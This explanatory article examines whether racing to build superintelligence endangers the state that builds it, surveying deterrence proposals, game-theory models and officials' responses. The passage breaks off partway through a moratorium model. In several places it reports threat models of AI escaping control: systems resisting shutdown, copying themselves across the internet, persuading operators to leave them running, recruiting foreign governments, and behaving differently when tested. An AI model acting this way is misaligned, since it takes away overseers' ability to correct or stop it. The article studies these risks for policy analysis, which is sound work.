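# Uncontrolled superintelligence as a threat to the state that builds it: the argument, deterrence proposals and how officials respond

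## What does it mean to call uncontrolled superintelligence a threat to the state that builds it?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that would greatly exceed human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Defence planners are interested in it because the first state to own such a system might gain a military lead that no rival could overcome. Some advisers who accept this premise tell the United States to build superintelligence before China does, since coming second would leave the country at China's mercy. Others who accept it reply that a state racing to build superintelligence endangers itself, because a machine able to overpower any army could also overpower its maker's, and rivals who learn of the project may attack before it succeeds.

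That reply is the self-endangerment argument. It appeals to a government's interest in its own survival, so an official can accept it without caring about humanity at large. Its main premise also comes from the advocates of racing, whom it opposes. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses their assumptions about the power of the technology to argue against racing.

### The basic terms

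Superintelligence means AI more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means a system that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, suggest that a superintelligence might be as far above us as we are above frogs or fieldmice. This definition is loose, and Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, concede that the field has not agreed on one. The political scientist James Fearon objects that nobody can usefully define something that, by hypothesis, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. That is a fair reply, but it does little to help an intelligence agency decide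 what to look for in a rival's data centre.

Loss of control means that people can no longer meaningfully constrain what an AI system does. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes several ways this could happen. An army or an economy could hand one decision after another to AI, each for a sensible reason, until nobody could switch the systems off without causing a collapse. One person could deliberately release a capable system that has no safeguards. Or AI systems could take over AI research and advance it faster than people can supervise. The paper illustrates this last possibility with 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the copies together sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

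Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening harm that the attacker will not accept. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China but would not risk losing even one major American city to do so. A decisive military advantage is a lead large enough to overcome rivals' defences, including their nuclear deterrents. A system that could locate every Chinese missile submarine and mobile launcher would give the United States such an advantage, because China could no longer credibly threaten to destroy an American city.

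A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make others less safe and prompt them to respond. Europe in 1914 is a standard example, and Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, used it in Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI* (2018). Railways and telegraphs let the great powers field huge armies quickly, which gave each a reason to strike before the others were ready. When the Kaiser asked whether Germany could fight Russia but not France, his generals said no, because changing the plan would have thrown the army into chaos. AI may make the dilemma worse. Planes and missiles are easy to count, as Rendall and colleagues point out, but two governments could disagree widely about how far the same AI programme shifts the balance of power.

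Securitization, a term from the study of international relations, means presenting an issue as a threat to survival to justify exceptional measures. Fear that Nazi Germany would build an atomic bomb justified the Manhattan Project, a secret programme that cost 0.4% of American GDP, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. In the dispute over superintelligence, advocates of racing want officials to see a Chinese lead as the threat to survival, while advocates of caution want them to see uncontrolled superintelligence that way. The late political scientist Nathan Sears, who studied why states so often fail to treat dangers to all of humanity as threats to themselves, would have expected the advocates of caution to have the harder task.

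The self-endangerment argument concerns a race to be first to superintelligence, which is narrower than AI competition as a whole. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports a rough consensus among scholars that the broader competition is not an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a particular weapon. A government could try to stay ahead of China in chips, software and military uses of AI without racing to superintelligence, and Katzke and Futerman argue that this was still the dominant American position at the end of 2024.

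### Two routes to harm

A state that builds a superintelligence could lose control of it and be harmed by it. Engineers train modern AI systems by rewarding behaviour that looks right rather than by writing their goals directly, and the reward is only a stand-in for what the engineers want. Rendall and colleagues explain that capable systems often find unintended ways to collect the reward, and that trainers can see what a system does without knowing why. They argue that current systems already knowingly break rules to get reward, and cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. A superintelligence with the wrong goal could do great damage without being hostile to anyone, because almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources and to keep people from switching it off. A system far cleverer than its operators could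 copy itself across the internet or persuade them to leave it running.

How likely a state is to lose control of a superintelligence is disputed, but the argument that this would threaten its security does not depend on a high probability. States racing to build superintelligence assume that it could defeat any military. If they are right, losing control of it would endanger the state that built it. The damage would also extend to other states. Roussel and colleagues call loss of control a "public cost", one that falls on both the developer and its rival.

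The other danger to the builder is how a rival may react. A rival government has two reasons to want the project stopped: the builder may lose control of the superintelligence, and everyone would suffer, or it may keep control and impose its terms on the rival. Hendrycks and colleagues expect either prospect to tempt states into sabotage, from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres. They propose turning this threat of sabotage into a standing deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. They recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these precedents are better evidence that governments consider such attacks than that they carry them out.

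Rendall and colleagues accept the overall argument but are cautious about the claim that building superintelligence could provoke a rival to attack. They argue that policymakers who regard superintelligence as science fiction will not start a war over it, and they find it hard to picture China or the United States, both nuclear-armed, attacking the other over what looks like harmless research. Yet they also note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become much more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself. The danger of provoking a rival therefore depends heavily on what the rival believes, whereas a system can escape control even if no other country has heard of superintelligence.

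The two threats also have different remedies. If engineers found a reliable way to control superintelligence, the builder's own system would stop being a threat to it, but rivals would have at least as much reason to attack, and perhaps more, since Beijing would fear a superintelligence that obeys Washington. A government could also hide and harden its data centres and threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked them, without reducing the danger from the system inside.

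### Why the threat is unfamiliar

Officials usually hear about two other dangers from AI. The first is misuse by terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 despite the group's limited expertise. With step-by-step help from an AI system, a similar group might produce something far deadlier. The second danger is that China will reach some military breakthrough before the United States does.

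In both cases, somebody hostile is giving the AI its orders. Security institutions know how to respond to hostile people. They can keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and they can outspend, outbuild or deter a rival. None of this helps when the danger comes from a project the state is funding and no enemy is involved. Outspending the rival may bring that danger closer. If the project provokes an attack, there is an enemy, but the builder has given that enemy a motive, and putting more effort into the project strengthens it.

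The categories sometimes overlap. A terrorist who releases an unsafeguarded AI agent both misuses AI and causes a loss of control, and a spy who steals a half-tested system could lose control of it in another country. But an official who has been briefed only on bioterrorism or Chinese chip production has not yet heard the claim that their own country's AI project could be the source of the danger.

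### From Danzig's warning to the call for a Manhattan Project

Danzig had put an early version of this claim to the American military in May 2018, in *Technology Roulette*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its central point was that "superiority is not synonymous with security". Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital networks, he predicted that "the American national security establishment will lose control of what it creates", and would do so repeatedly. New technologies are complex and opaque, they interact in ways their designers did not foresee, and they spread quickly to countries with lower safety standards. Danzig argued that deterrence offers no protection here because it discourages attacks but has no effect on accidents.

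Danzig drew his evidence from ordinary military failures. Breaking Defense illustrated his argument with two examples. The Castle Bravo nuclear test at Bikini Atoll exceeded its expected yield and exposed more than 600 people to fallout. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British jet as hostile, the human operator did not override it in time, and both crewmen died. The Army then took its Patriot batteries off automatic mode, but one unit misunderstood an order, switched automatic mode back on and killed a US Navy pilot. Danzig concluded that keeping a "human in the loop" had little and declining benefit.

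In these cases machines failed, but they did not pursue aims of their own, and Danzig was writing about AI, synthetic biology and autonomous weapons together. He wanted the Pentagon to design for failure and to plan for accidents as seriously as for attacks. He also wanted it to work with opponents on shared controls and reporting, because an accident in a Chinese or Russian laboratory could become an American problem. He did not ask it to stop pursuing superiority. The self-endangerment argument applies his distinction between superiority and security to a far more extreme technology, so the record of past accidents only partly supports the argument.

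Part of the American security establishment was already asking related questions. Danzig's report reproduced a checklist that Jason Matheny used before approving new programmes when he was director of IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. It included the questions of whether the country would regret having developed a technology if someone leaked, stole or copied it, and how foreign intelligence services could misinterpret the programme. The second question is close to the worry about provoking a rival, but the checklist did not cover whether the technology might act against its makers.

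Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on global catastrophic risks, paid for Danzig to write the report and then granted $400,352 so that he could keep presenting its ideas to American officials and to security leaders abroad. Retired General James Cartwright, a former vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, took part in the launch event held by CNAS (2018), alongside staff from IARPA and from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Among later papers on the theme, *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) denied that an AI arms race existed but listed loss of human control and hurried testing among the risks of military competition. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) used Danzig's prediction to explain why competitors might accept a risk of extinction to avoid losing to each other.

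Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case for racing in his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He compared the lead that superintelligence would give a country with the one held in the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. He argued that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be just as decisive. In his view, it could even defeat nuclear deterrents by finding submarines and sending swarms of tiny drones to disable an enemy's weapons. He thought China could compete by building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms, and he concluded that "the United States must win".

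Aschenbrenner expected extreme safety risks, including loss of control, while AI systems were rapidly improving themselves, and he saw those risks as a reason to race. He reasoned that a country two years ahead could stop for six months to check that its systems were safe, while a country two months ahead would have no margin. He called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", since any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see how much it could gain by breaking the treaty. Rendall and colleagues object that this plan requires China to do nothing while America pulls ahead, and then to accept American terms or be defeated with tolerable losses. It also requires an American government that would use its lead to work on safety. The objection identifies a real gap in Aschenbrenner's argument, although it does not show that a treaty would hold.

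Five months later the race gained official backing. In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI its first key recommendation. All 12 commissioners voted to approve the report. The Commission asked Congress for multiyear contracting authority and funding for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating, which gives a project's orders top priority with defence suppliers. Neither measure concerns keeping control of the resulting system. The Commission's definition of AGI also includes surpassing the sharpest human minds at every task, which most writers would call superintelligence.

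In February 2025, Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, whether humans could lose control of such a system. Kuiken replied, "I would rather have the United States government with this capability", and said he preferred American democracy to the Chinese government "any day of the week". He added that the country would have to confront risks along the way. He mainly discussed the danger of a Chinese lead, although Axios had asked about a machine that might obey neither government.

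Hendrycks and colleagues answered the Commission the following month. They wrote that a desert compound full of AI chips would be visible to satellites and open to attack, and that China would not wait to receive American orders or to share the consequences of an American mistake. The self-endangerment argument raises three questions. The first is whether Hendrycks, his colleagues and the other critics are right, which depends on game theory, the odds of losing control and how rivals would behave. The second is whether officials believe the argument. Belief in the danger is not enough to show that they do, since Aschenbrenner believed in it and still wanted to race. The third is whether officials who do believe that racing is self-defeating act on that belief when their own government is competing and they cannot be sure that the other side will stop.

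## Why might a race to superintelligence defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman offer an internal critique, arguing from what advocates of racing already believe. They do not need to persuade anyone that superintelligence is possible, because a reader who doubts it has no reason to race. But their conclusion depends on the premises they accept. If superintelligence would not give its first owner a decisive military advantage, much of their argument fails, and so does most of the case for racing.

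### What Katzke and Futerman grant

The main premise of the case for racing is that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that this requires a sudden jump in military power. If power rose gradually, rivals could keep up with their own projects, or see what was coming and interfere. Advocates of racing must therefore assume that superintelligence would be like the atomic bomb, a single invention that changes the balance of power at once. The Industrial Revolution doesn't fit their argument, because its technologies spread gradually and other states had time to adopt them.

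Katzke and Futerman also grant that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival, a view called defensive realism. Advocates of racing need this premise too, because they expect China's leaders to understand what the technology could do and therefore to compete. But leaders who understand that would also have reason to fear an American project.

### War before the system is ready

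That fear creates a risk of great-power war. A nuclear arsenal protects a country only if enough of it would survive a surprise attack. In 1990 Washington and Moscow agreed to prioritize weapons that could survive one, so that neither side would gain by striking first. Chinese strategists write of "asymmetric strategic stability", which also depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. A superintelligence that could disable China's arsenal would leave only China vulnerable.

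Katzke and Futerman argue that a rival that saw this coming would have to choose between permanent subordination and attacking while it still could. It might try a limited attack, using cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even a small nuclear weapon, and bet that Washington would not respond with all-out nuclear war. They cite a war game about AI races in which players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

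The United States could avoid this danger if its rivals had not grasped what superintelligence could do, but then they would not be racing, and it would have no reason to race either. It could try to hide the project, but electricity use, chip supplies and the movements of researchers would reveal it, and even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union. China might hold back if it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to spare for safety. Good security could keep China from stealing the research and erasing the American lead, but it would leave force as China's main option.

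The argument's weak point is that it relies on a war staying limited. Katzke and Futerman concede that full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for China as an American superintelligence. A government that puts survival first might therefore hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. Whether China would attack depends on how its planners judge the risk of escalation, which the argument's premises do not establish.

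### Losing control of a system that can defeat armies

Suppose that nobody attacks and the United States finishes its superintelligence. If the system can overcome Chinese or Russian forces, it could probably overcome American ones too, so the more powerful it is, the worse the consequences of losing control of it. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which does nothing until people launch it, a superintelligence would act on its own. Katzke and Futerman note that this autonomy is a large part of its military value. The builder could not remove that autonomy without giving up much of the advantage.

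This step has a small gap, because a superintelligence that could defeat China with America's help might not be able to defeat America. Under American command, it would have American factories, satellites and troops, while an escaped system might start with none of them. But Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor, who suggests that an escaped system could seek help from foreign governments that have little to lose, sending them copies of itself, engineering instructions and a promise of world domination.

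The argument so far concerns how bad a loss of control would be, but Katzke and Futerman also argue that a decisive advantage makes one more likely. The winning system would have to defeat today's armies, every other advanced AI system, and any coalition of the two that rivals could assemble. If those rivals are only a few months behind, the leader's system must improve extremely fast to get that far ahead. This would most likely happen if AI systems took over AI research and each generation built a better one.

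Katzke and Futerman think a leading state is unlikely to pull away slowly. Its rivals would see that they were going to lose and would steal the technology or attack. The benefits of gradual progress also tend to spread across borders, so the gap might never grow wide enough.

Fast improvement is dangerous because a method that controls one system may fail on a successor that is many times more capable. Engineers would have to notice the failure, understand it and invent a replacement before the next system arrived. If new generations arrived every two weeks instead of every two years, they would have only two weeks to do this. A state that improves its systems fast enough to gain a decisive lead therefore loses the time it needs to learn how to control them.

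Racing makes superintelligence harder to control, because each side has a reason to move researchers and computing power from control to capabilities. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing also leaves less time for safety research. If racing doubles the speed of development, each generation of AI is replaced in half the time, so safety researchers have half as long to study it and use it in their work. Even if they work just as hard, they will have done less by the time AI reaches any given level of capability.

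Companies already show some of this behaviour. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage reports that leading companies were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks with a new model. Two years earlier, companies had sometimes held models back for many months. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did so. Brundage accepts that testers may have become more efficient, but he argues that companies would then have fixed more known faults before release. A government project might be more careful than a company, but it would also be under pressure from a rival it feared far more than companies fear their competitors.

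Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, since experts disagree. They argue that whatever estimate a reader starts with should rise on the assumption that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, and rise again if states race. Their argument therefore doesn't depend on a particular estimate, but it also doesn't tell a government whether the risk is high enough to change its plans. Officials who thought that a Chinese superintelligence was the alternative would hardly worry if the risk tripled from one in ten thousand, though they should if it tripled from one in ten.

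### The winner's own democracy

Even if a state avoided war and kept control of its superintelligence, the system could threaten the state's own democracy. Advocates of racing usually say they want to protect liberal democracy. Katzke and Futerman reply that a system stronger than any foreign army would also be stronger than Congress, the courts and the police. A few people in a company or a security agency would control it, and they could carry out a coup far more easily than anyone can today. Engineers might build the system to refuse unlawful orders, as soldiers should. But somebody would have to decide which principles it should put above its operators' instructions, and a rushed, secret project would leave little time for public debate about the choice.

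This danger fits less well with the premise that states care above all about survival, because a state can survive the end of its democracy. A president who expected to control the system might even welcome that change, so legislators, judges and citizens have more reason to worry about it than the president does.

*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), a shorter version for the public, describes the three dangers as successive barriers. To win, a state must avoid an attack, then keep control of the system, then preserve its own political order. The risks add up even when each looks tolerable. A state with a hypothetical 80% chance of getting past each barrier would have only about a 51% chance of getting past all three.

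### What the "triple risk" adds

Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, name three risks: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war and losing control. They also warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home, but they do not count this concentration of power among the three.

Rendall and colleagues' main addition is that racing could lead to the outcome racers fear, being overtaken. At most one side can win, and it might not be the United States. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. If they are right, a conspicuous American effort could create the competitor that Washington fears. This argument is much weaker if China is already racing in secret.

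*The Manhattan Trap* also describes how a race could lead to war without anyone deciding to destroy a rival's project. Armed forces under pressure to move faster might let machines make more decisions, perhaps including whether to launch nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A cyberattack could disable one side's weapons without its knowledge, so that both sides enter a crisis expecting to win. A race would also add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. These dangers could all arise without superintelligence, so they should concern even officials who reject the paper's premises.

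Rendall and colleagues offer some evidence of how likely loss of control is, which Katzke and Futerman do not. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This is only opinion, and an AI system that seeks power may not get it. Rendall and colleagues also point out that leading AI systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour, which makes it harder to predict from tests how they will act in use. They quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident either that the risk was large or that there was none.

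A more modest proposal than a treaty is for rival states to share research on how to control superintelligence. No state benefits when a rival loses control of one, so each has a reason to share what it learns, even without an agreement. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research would not end a race, but it would make whoever finished first more likely to know how to control the result.

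### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Aschenbrenner objects in *The Free World Must Prevail*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, that a country with a "healthy lead" would have time to pause for safety.

Katzke and Futerman's account of war suggests that a lead large enough to give the leading state time for safety would also give its rivals the strongest reason to attack. A small lead would provoke them less but leave no time for safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that spies could wipe out the lead. They put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level cybersecurity scale, where level five means that a company can resist a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They doubt that companies could reach level four or five within a few months.

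They also ask whether a racing government would use its lead. They borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers stay safe as long as their most capable system remains within the range they know how to handle. Tests and forecasts can warn developers that they are about to leave this range, but that helps little if they cannot stop, and racing makes them less able to stop.

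Aschenbrenner could still answer that stopping is easier with a large lead. The disagreement is then about whether leaders would ever believe their lead was large enough to let them stop. They would have to rely on intelligence about a rival's secret programme, and if that intelligence was uncertain, cautious leaders would always favour carrying on.

### Whether control may prove tractable

Controlling superintelligence might also be easier than the critics fear. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls it an unsolved but "solvable" problem. Yet he warns that "things could very easily go off the rails during a rapid intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors. He therefore accepts the link between speed and danger that Katzke and Futerman rely on.

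Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out a stronger version of the objection before replying to it. Safety research may depend on more advanced AI, because lessons from weak systems may not apply to powerful ones and powerful systems could do some of the research themselves. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher for this purpose. If safety research does depend on more advanced AI, slowing AI development would also delay progress in safety.

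They reply that racing still leaves less time for safety work at each level of capability, and that control would solve only part of the problem. They list five ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, only one of which is a takeover by a system with the wrong goals. In the other four, people misuse a system that obeys them, a rival starts a preventive war, rapid changes overwhelm one institution after another, or people gradually hand over power to AI systems that do exactly as they are told. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, treaties and public debate, which faster computers do little to speed up.

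If engineers found a reliable way to control superintelligence early on, the only remaining reasons not to race would be the dangers of war and concentrated power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing as a bet that the technical problem of control is fairly easy. Nobody can know in advance whether it is, because the systems that would provide decisive evidence do not yet exist.

### The case for moving faster

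Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in the RAND collection that slow development could be more dangerous than fast development. She thinks states are most likely to blunder into war while they are unsure what their rivals can do. This kind of uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI increases the uncertainty because its capabilities are hard to judge from outside. Faster and more open development would shorten the uncertain period. Once AGI arrived, it could also help leaders avoid misunderstandings, for example by predicting how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

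The argument depends on openness as well as speed. Kreps assumes that governments could at least see rivals' scores on standard tests and how much computing power they use to train their systems. But states in a race have strong reasons to hide this information, and Kreps admits that an open state could lose out to a secretive one. The collection's editors think the disagreement between Kreps and Brundage will probably depend on whether competition makes openness less likely.

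The benefit of acceleration also depends on how far away AGI is. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, which would leave a long, uncertain period to shorten. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If Brundage is closer to the truth, acceleration would save little time and reduce the limited time left for safety.

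Clarity could even be harmful if superintelligence gives a decisive advantage, because a rival that can see it is about to lose has the strongest reason to attack. Kreps considers the danger that an AI system will give leaders bad information, but not the danger that it will pursue aims of its own. Her essay therefore challenges the claim that racing leads to war, but does not address the argument about loss of control.

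### Whether the advantage would be decisive

The most serious objection is to a premise both sides share, that a single invention could leave one country in command of the others. *Engines of power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2023) compares AI with electricity, a general-purpose technology that changed many parts of warfare over many decades. Horowitz (2018) had made a similar comparison in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. The dynamo dates from 1866 and the electrical transformer from 1886, but armed forces took decades to adopt electrical equipment across their branches. If AI follows the same path, no single invention will give one country that command.

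Katzke and Futerman cite Ding and Dafoe to argue that rivals could keep up if progress were gradual. Ding and Dafoe agree that the military effects are slow, but they also deny that countries that fall behind will necessarily catch up. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, yet it lacked the industry to exploit electricity as fully as Britain. They calculate that its electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930. A gradual advantage could therefore be large and lasting, but a country would gain it by spreading AI through its economy and armed forces, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

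Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the advantage for a different reason, which is that the leader would need a wide gap in AI capabilities. If capabilities rose through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals could keep the gap narrow by stealing the leader's system or training their own on its outputs. An intelligence explosion might widen the gap quickly, but it would also increase the chance that the system escaped control, and then the decisive advantage might not belong to any state.

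James Fearon's essay in the RAND collection challenges the premise that superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and bombers almost simultaneously, without ever being able to test the operation. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its command systems from outside networks or hide bombs in the attacker's country in advance. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet Fearon thinks its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. He makes an exception for an AI that could control people's minds, but says that nuclear weapons might not be among our five biggest problems in that case. If superintelligence had such godlike powers, he adds, racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could safely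 trust even their own government with it.

If Fearon is right that superintelligence could not overcome nuclear deterrence, a Chinese superintelligence would not put the United States at China's mercy, and the main reason to race would disappear. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that the race would no longer have a finish line, just as there is no race to a particular level of GDP. China would also have less reason to attack an American project. Nobody could infer that the system could defeat its builder, or that it must have improved at a dangerous speed, because both inferences rest on the claim that it could defeat everyone else. An official who says that superintelligence will not be that powerful therefore answers both Aschenbrenner and much of *The Manhattan Trap*.

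The two cases do not weaken equally, however. In the same collection, the strategist Karl Mueller raises the possibility that Beijing might attack because it wrongly believed an American superintelligence could disarm it. Nuclear deterrence works against governments because they have cities to lose, but it offers no obvious protection against an AI system that copies itself from one data centre to another. Fearon says that he has no considered view on threats of that kind. Such a system could do great harm to the country that built it without being able to defeat every army in the world. But advocates of caution would need to show this with evidence about AI systems themselves, since they could no longer rely on the racers' own assumptions.

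## When would a self-interested state prefer restraint to racing?

A government can accept that a superintelligence might destroy it and still have a sound reason to build one. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with numbers. Suppose the United States is about to build a superintelligence and puts its chance of fatally losing control at 10%. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. China would then either lose control of the system or use it to dominate the United States, and American leaders consider all of these outcomes equally bad. Holding back is therefore twice as likely as building to lead to the worst outcome, so a state that puts its own survival first will build.

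A frightening briefing would change this decision only if it raised the 10% estimate above 20%. An agreement could change the decision even if that estimate stayed at 10%. If a treaty cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%, say to 5%, holding back would be the safer choice, even though China might still cheat.

The decision also depends on treating Chinese domination as no better than extinction. The physicist Arthur Compton, discussing the risk that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere, thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to gamble with humanity's existence. A much milder view than Compton's would still favor waiting. If Chinese domination were a third as bad as extinction, and China also had a 10% chance of losing control, holding back would be equivalent to an 8% chance of extinction. The example also leaves out the danger that building provokes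 a war. If the chance of a ruinous war were more than about 11%, the total risk of building would exceed 20%.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

The example treats China's behaviour as a fixed probability, but China is making the same calculation about the United States. Game theory studies such choices, where each side's best move can depend on what it expects the other to do. People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other will, and to race if the other will not. The table shows what one state receives in each game. The trust dilemma uses Katzke and Futerman's numbers, and the prisoner's dilemma changes only one of them.

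| What the two states do | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| This state races alone | 2 | 12 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |
| This state holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state that races gets 12 instead of 10 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side races. Both sides therefore race and get 1 each. In the trust dilemma, if the other side holds back, a state gets 10 by holding back too and only 2 by racing. Mutual restraint is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. Mutual racing is also an equilibrium, because neither side wants to be the only one to stop.

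Katzke and Futerman's table seems to have two entries swapped. By convention, the first number in each cell belongs to the player whose choices label the rows. On that reading, a state that holds back alone gets 2 and one that races alone gets 0. Holding back would then be best whatever the other state did, so there would be no dilemma. But they write that a state should race if its rival does, which is true only if the lone racer gets the 2.

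These payoffs also determine how much a state must trust its rival before holding back is the better choice. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p is greater than 1 + p, that is, when p is greater than 1/9. A state that sees even a 12% chance of its rival holding back should therefore do the same.

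Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification, or checking that other states are keeping an agreement, could be "far from perfect" and still work. The general point is sound, but the 1/9 threshold depends heavily on the payoffs they chose. In their table, holding back alone is only one point worse than a mutual race, yet they assume that being at a rival's mercy is among the worst outcomes for a state. If holding back alone scored −80 instead of 0, a state would need to be 91% confident of its rival's restraint. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but few governments have trusted a rival that much without inspections.

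### How much danger is enough

Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the danger compares with the value of winning. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, models a simple case. If nobody builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gains as much as the other loses. If it loses control, both sides suffer doom. Racing against a rival that has stopped is then worse in expectation than stopping too once the probability of doom exceeds W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm of doom. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

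The essay answers the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence could not work unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". Ash's figure would be right only if doom were no worse than winning is good. Even once the risk of doom reaches the turning point, restraint is the better choice only if a state is confident enough that its rival will stop too. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the state would have to be certain of this at a risk of exactly 10%, and 44% confident at 20%. The essay is right that the fear of losing has no effect on the turning point, since a state whose rival has stopped is in no danger of losing. But that fear does raise the confidence a state needs. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the 44% would become 71%.

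A RAND model of governments choosing between cautious and accelerated development of AGI gives a similar result. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) assume that one of two countries will certainly be the first to develop AGI. If both develop at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Arriving first is worth A, arriving second is worth B, and if either country accelerates, both lose c because of the extra danger. A country that accelerates against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average and loses c.

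Suppose that first place is worth 10, second place is worth nothing, and a cautious country has a 20% chance of beating an accelerating one. A country then gains 3 by accelerating. If accelerating also brings a loss of less than 3, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is higher, caution becomes a stable choice for both, provided each is confident enough that the other will be cautious too. The confidence required is the gain divided by the loss, which is 50% when the loss is 6 and 10% when it is 30.

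Abraham and colleagues also model a game with many rounds, in which AGI could arrive in any round and ordinary AI earns money in the meantime. Caution is easier to sustain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in the next round, because a country that cheats then risks losing years of useful cooperation for a small chance at AGI. This suggests that governments would find an agreement easier to keep early on than when one of them is close to building AGI.

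### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues apply this reasoning to a moratorium, an agreed halt to the development of superintelligence. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium, but the team prints its equations in full, so anyone can test them.

In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. If both make the same choice, the more capable state is more likely to win. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1, and at 1 the loser gets nothing. Uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, σ, makes the result less predictable. The harm from uncontrolled superintelligence, C, is expressed as a multiple of the value of winning safely. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for everyone. A state that pauses and still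 wins does so safely.

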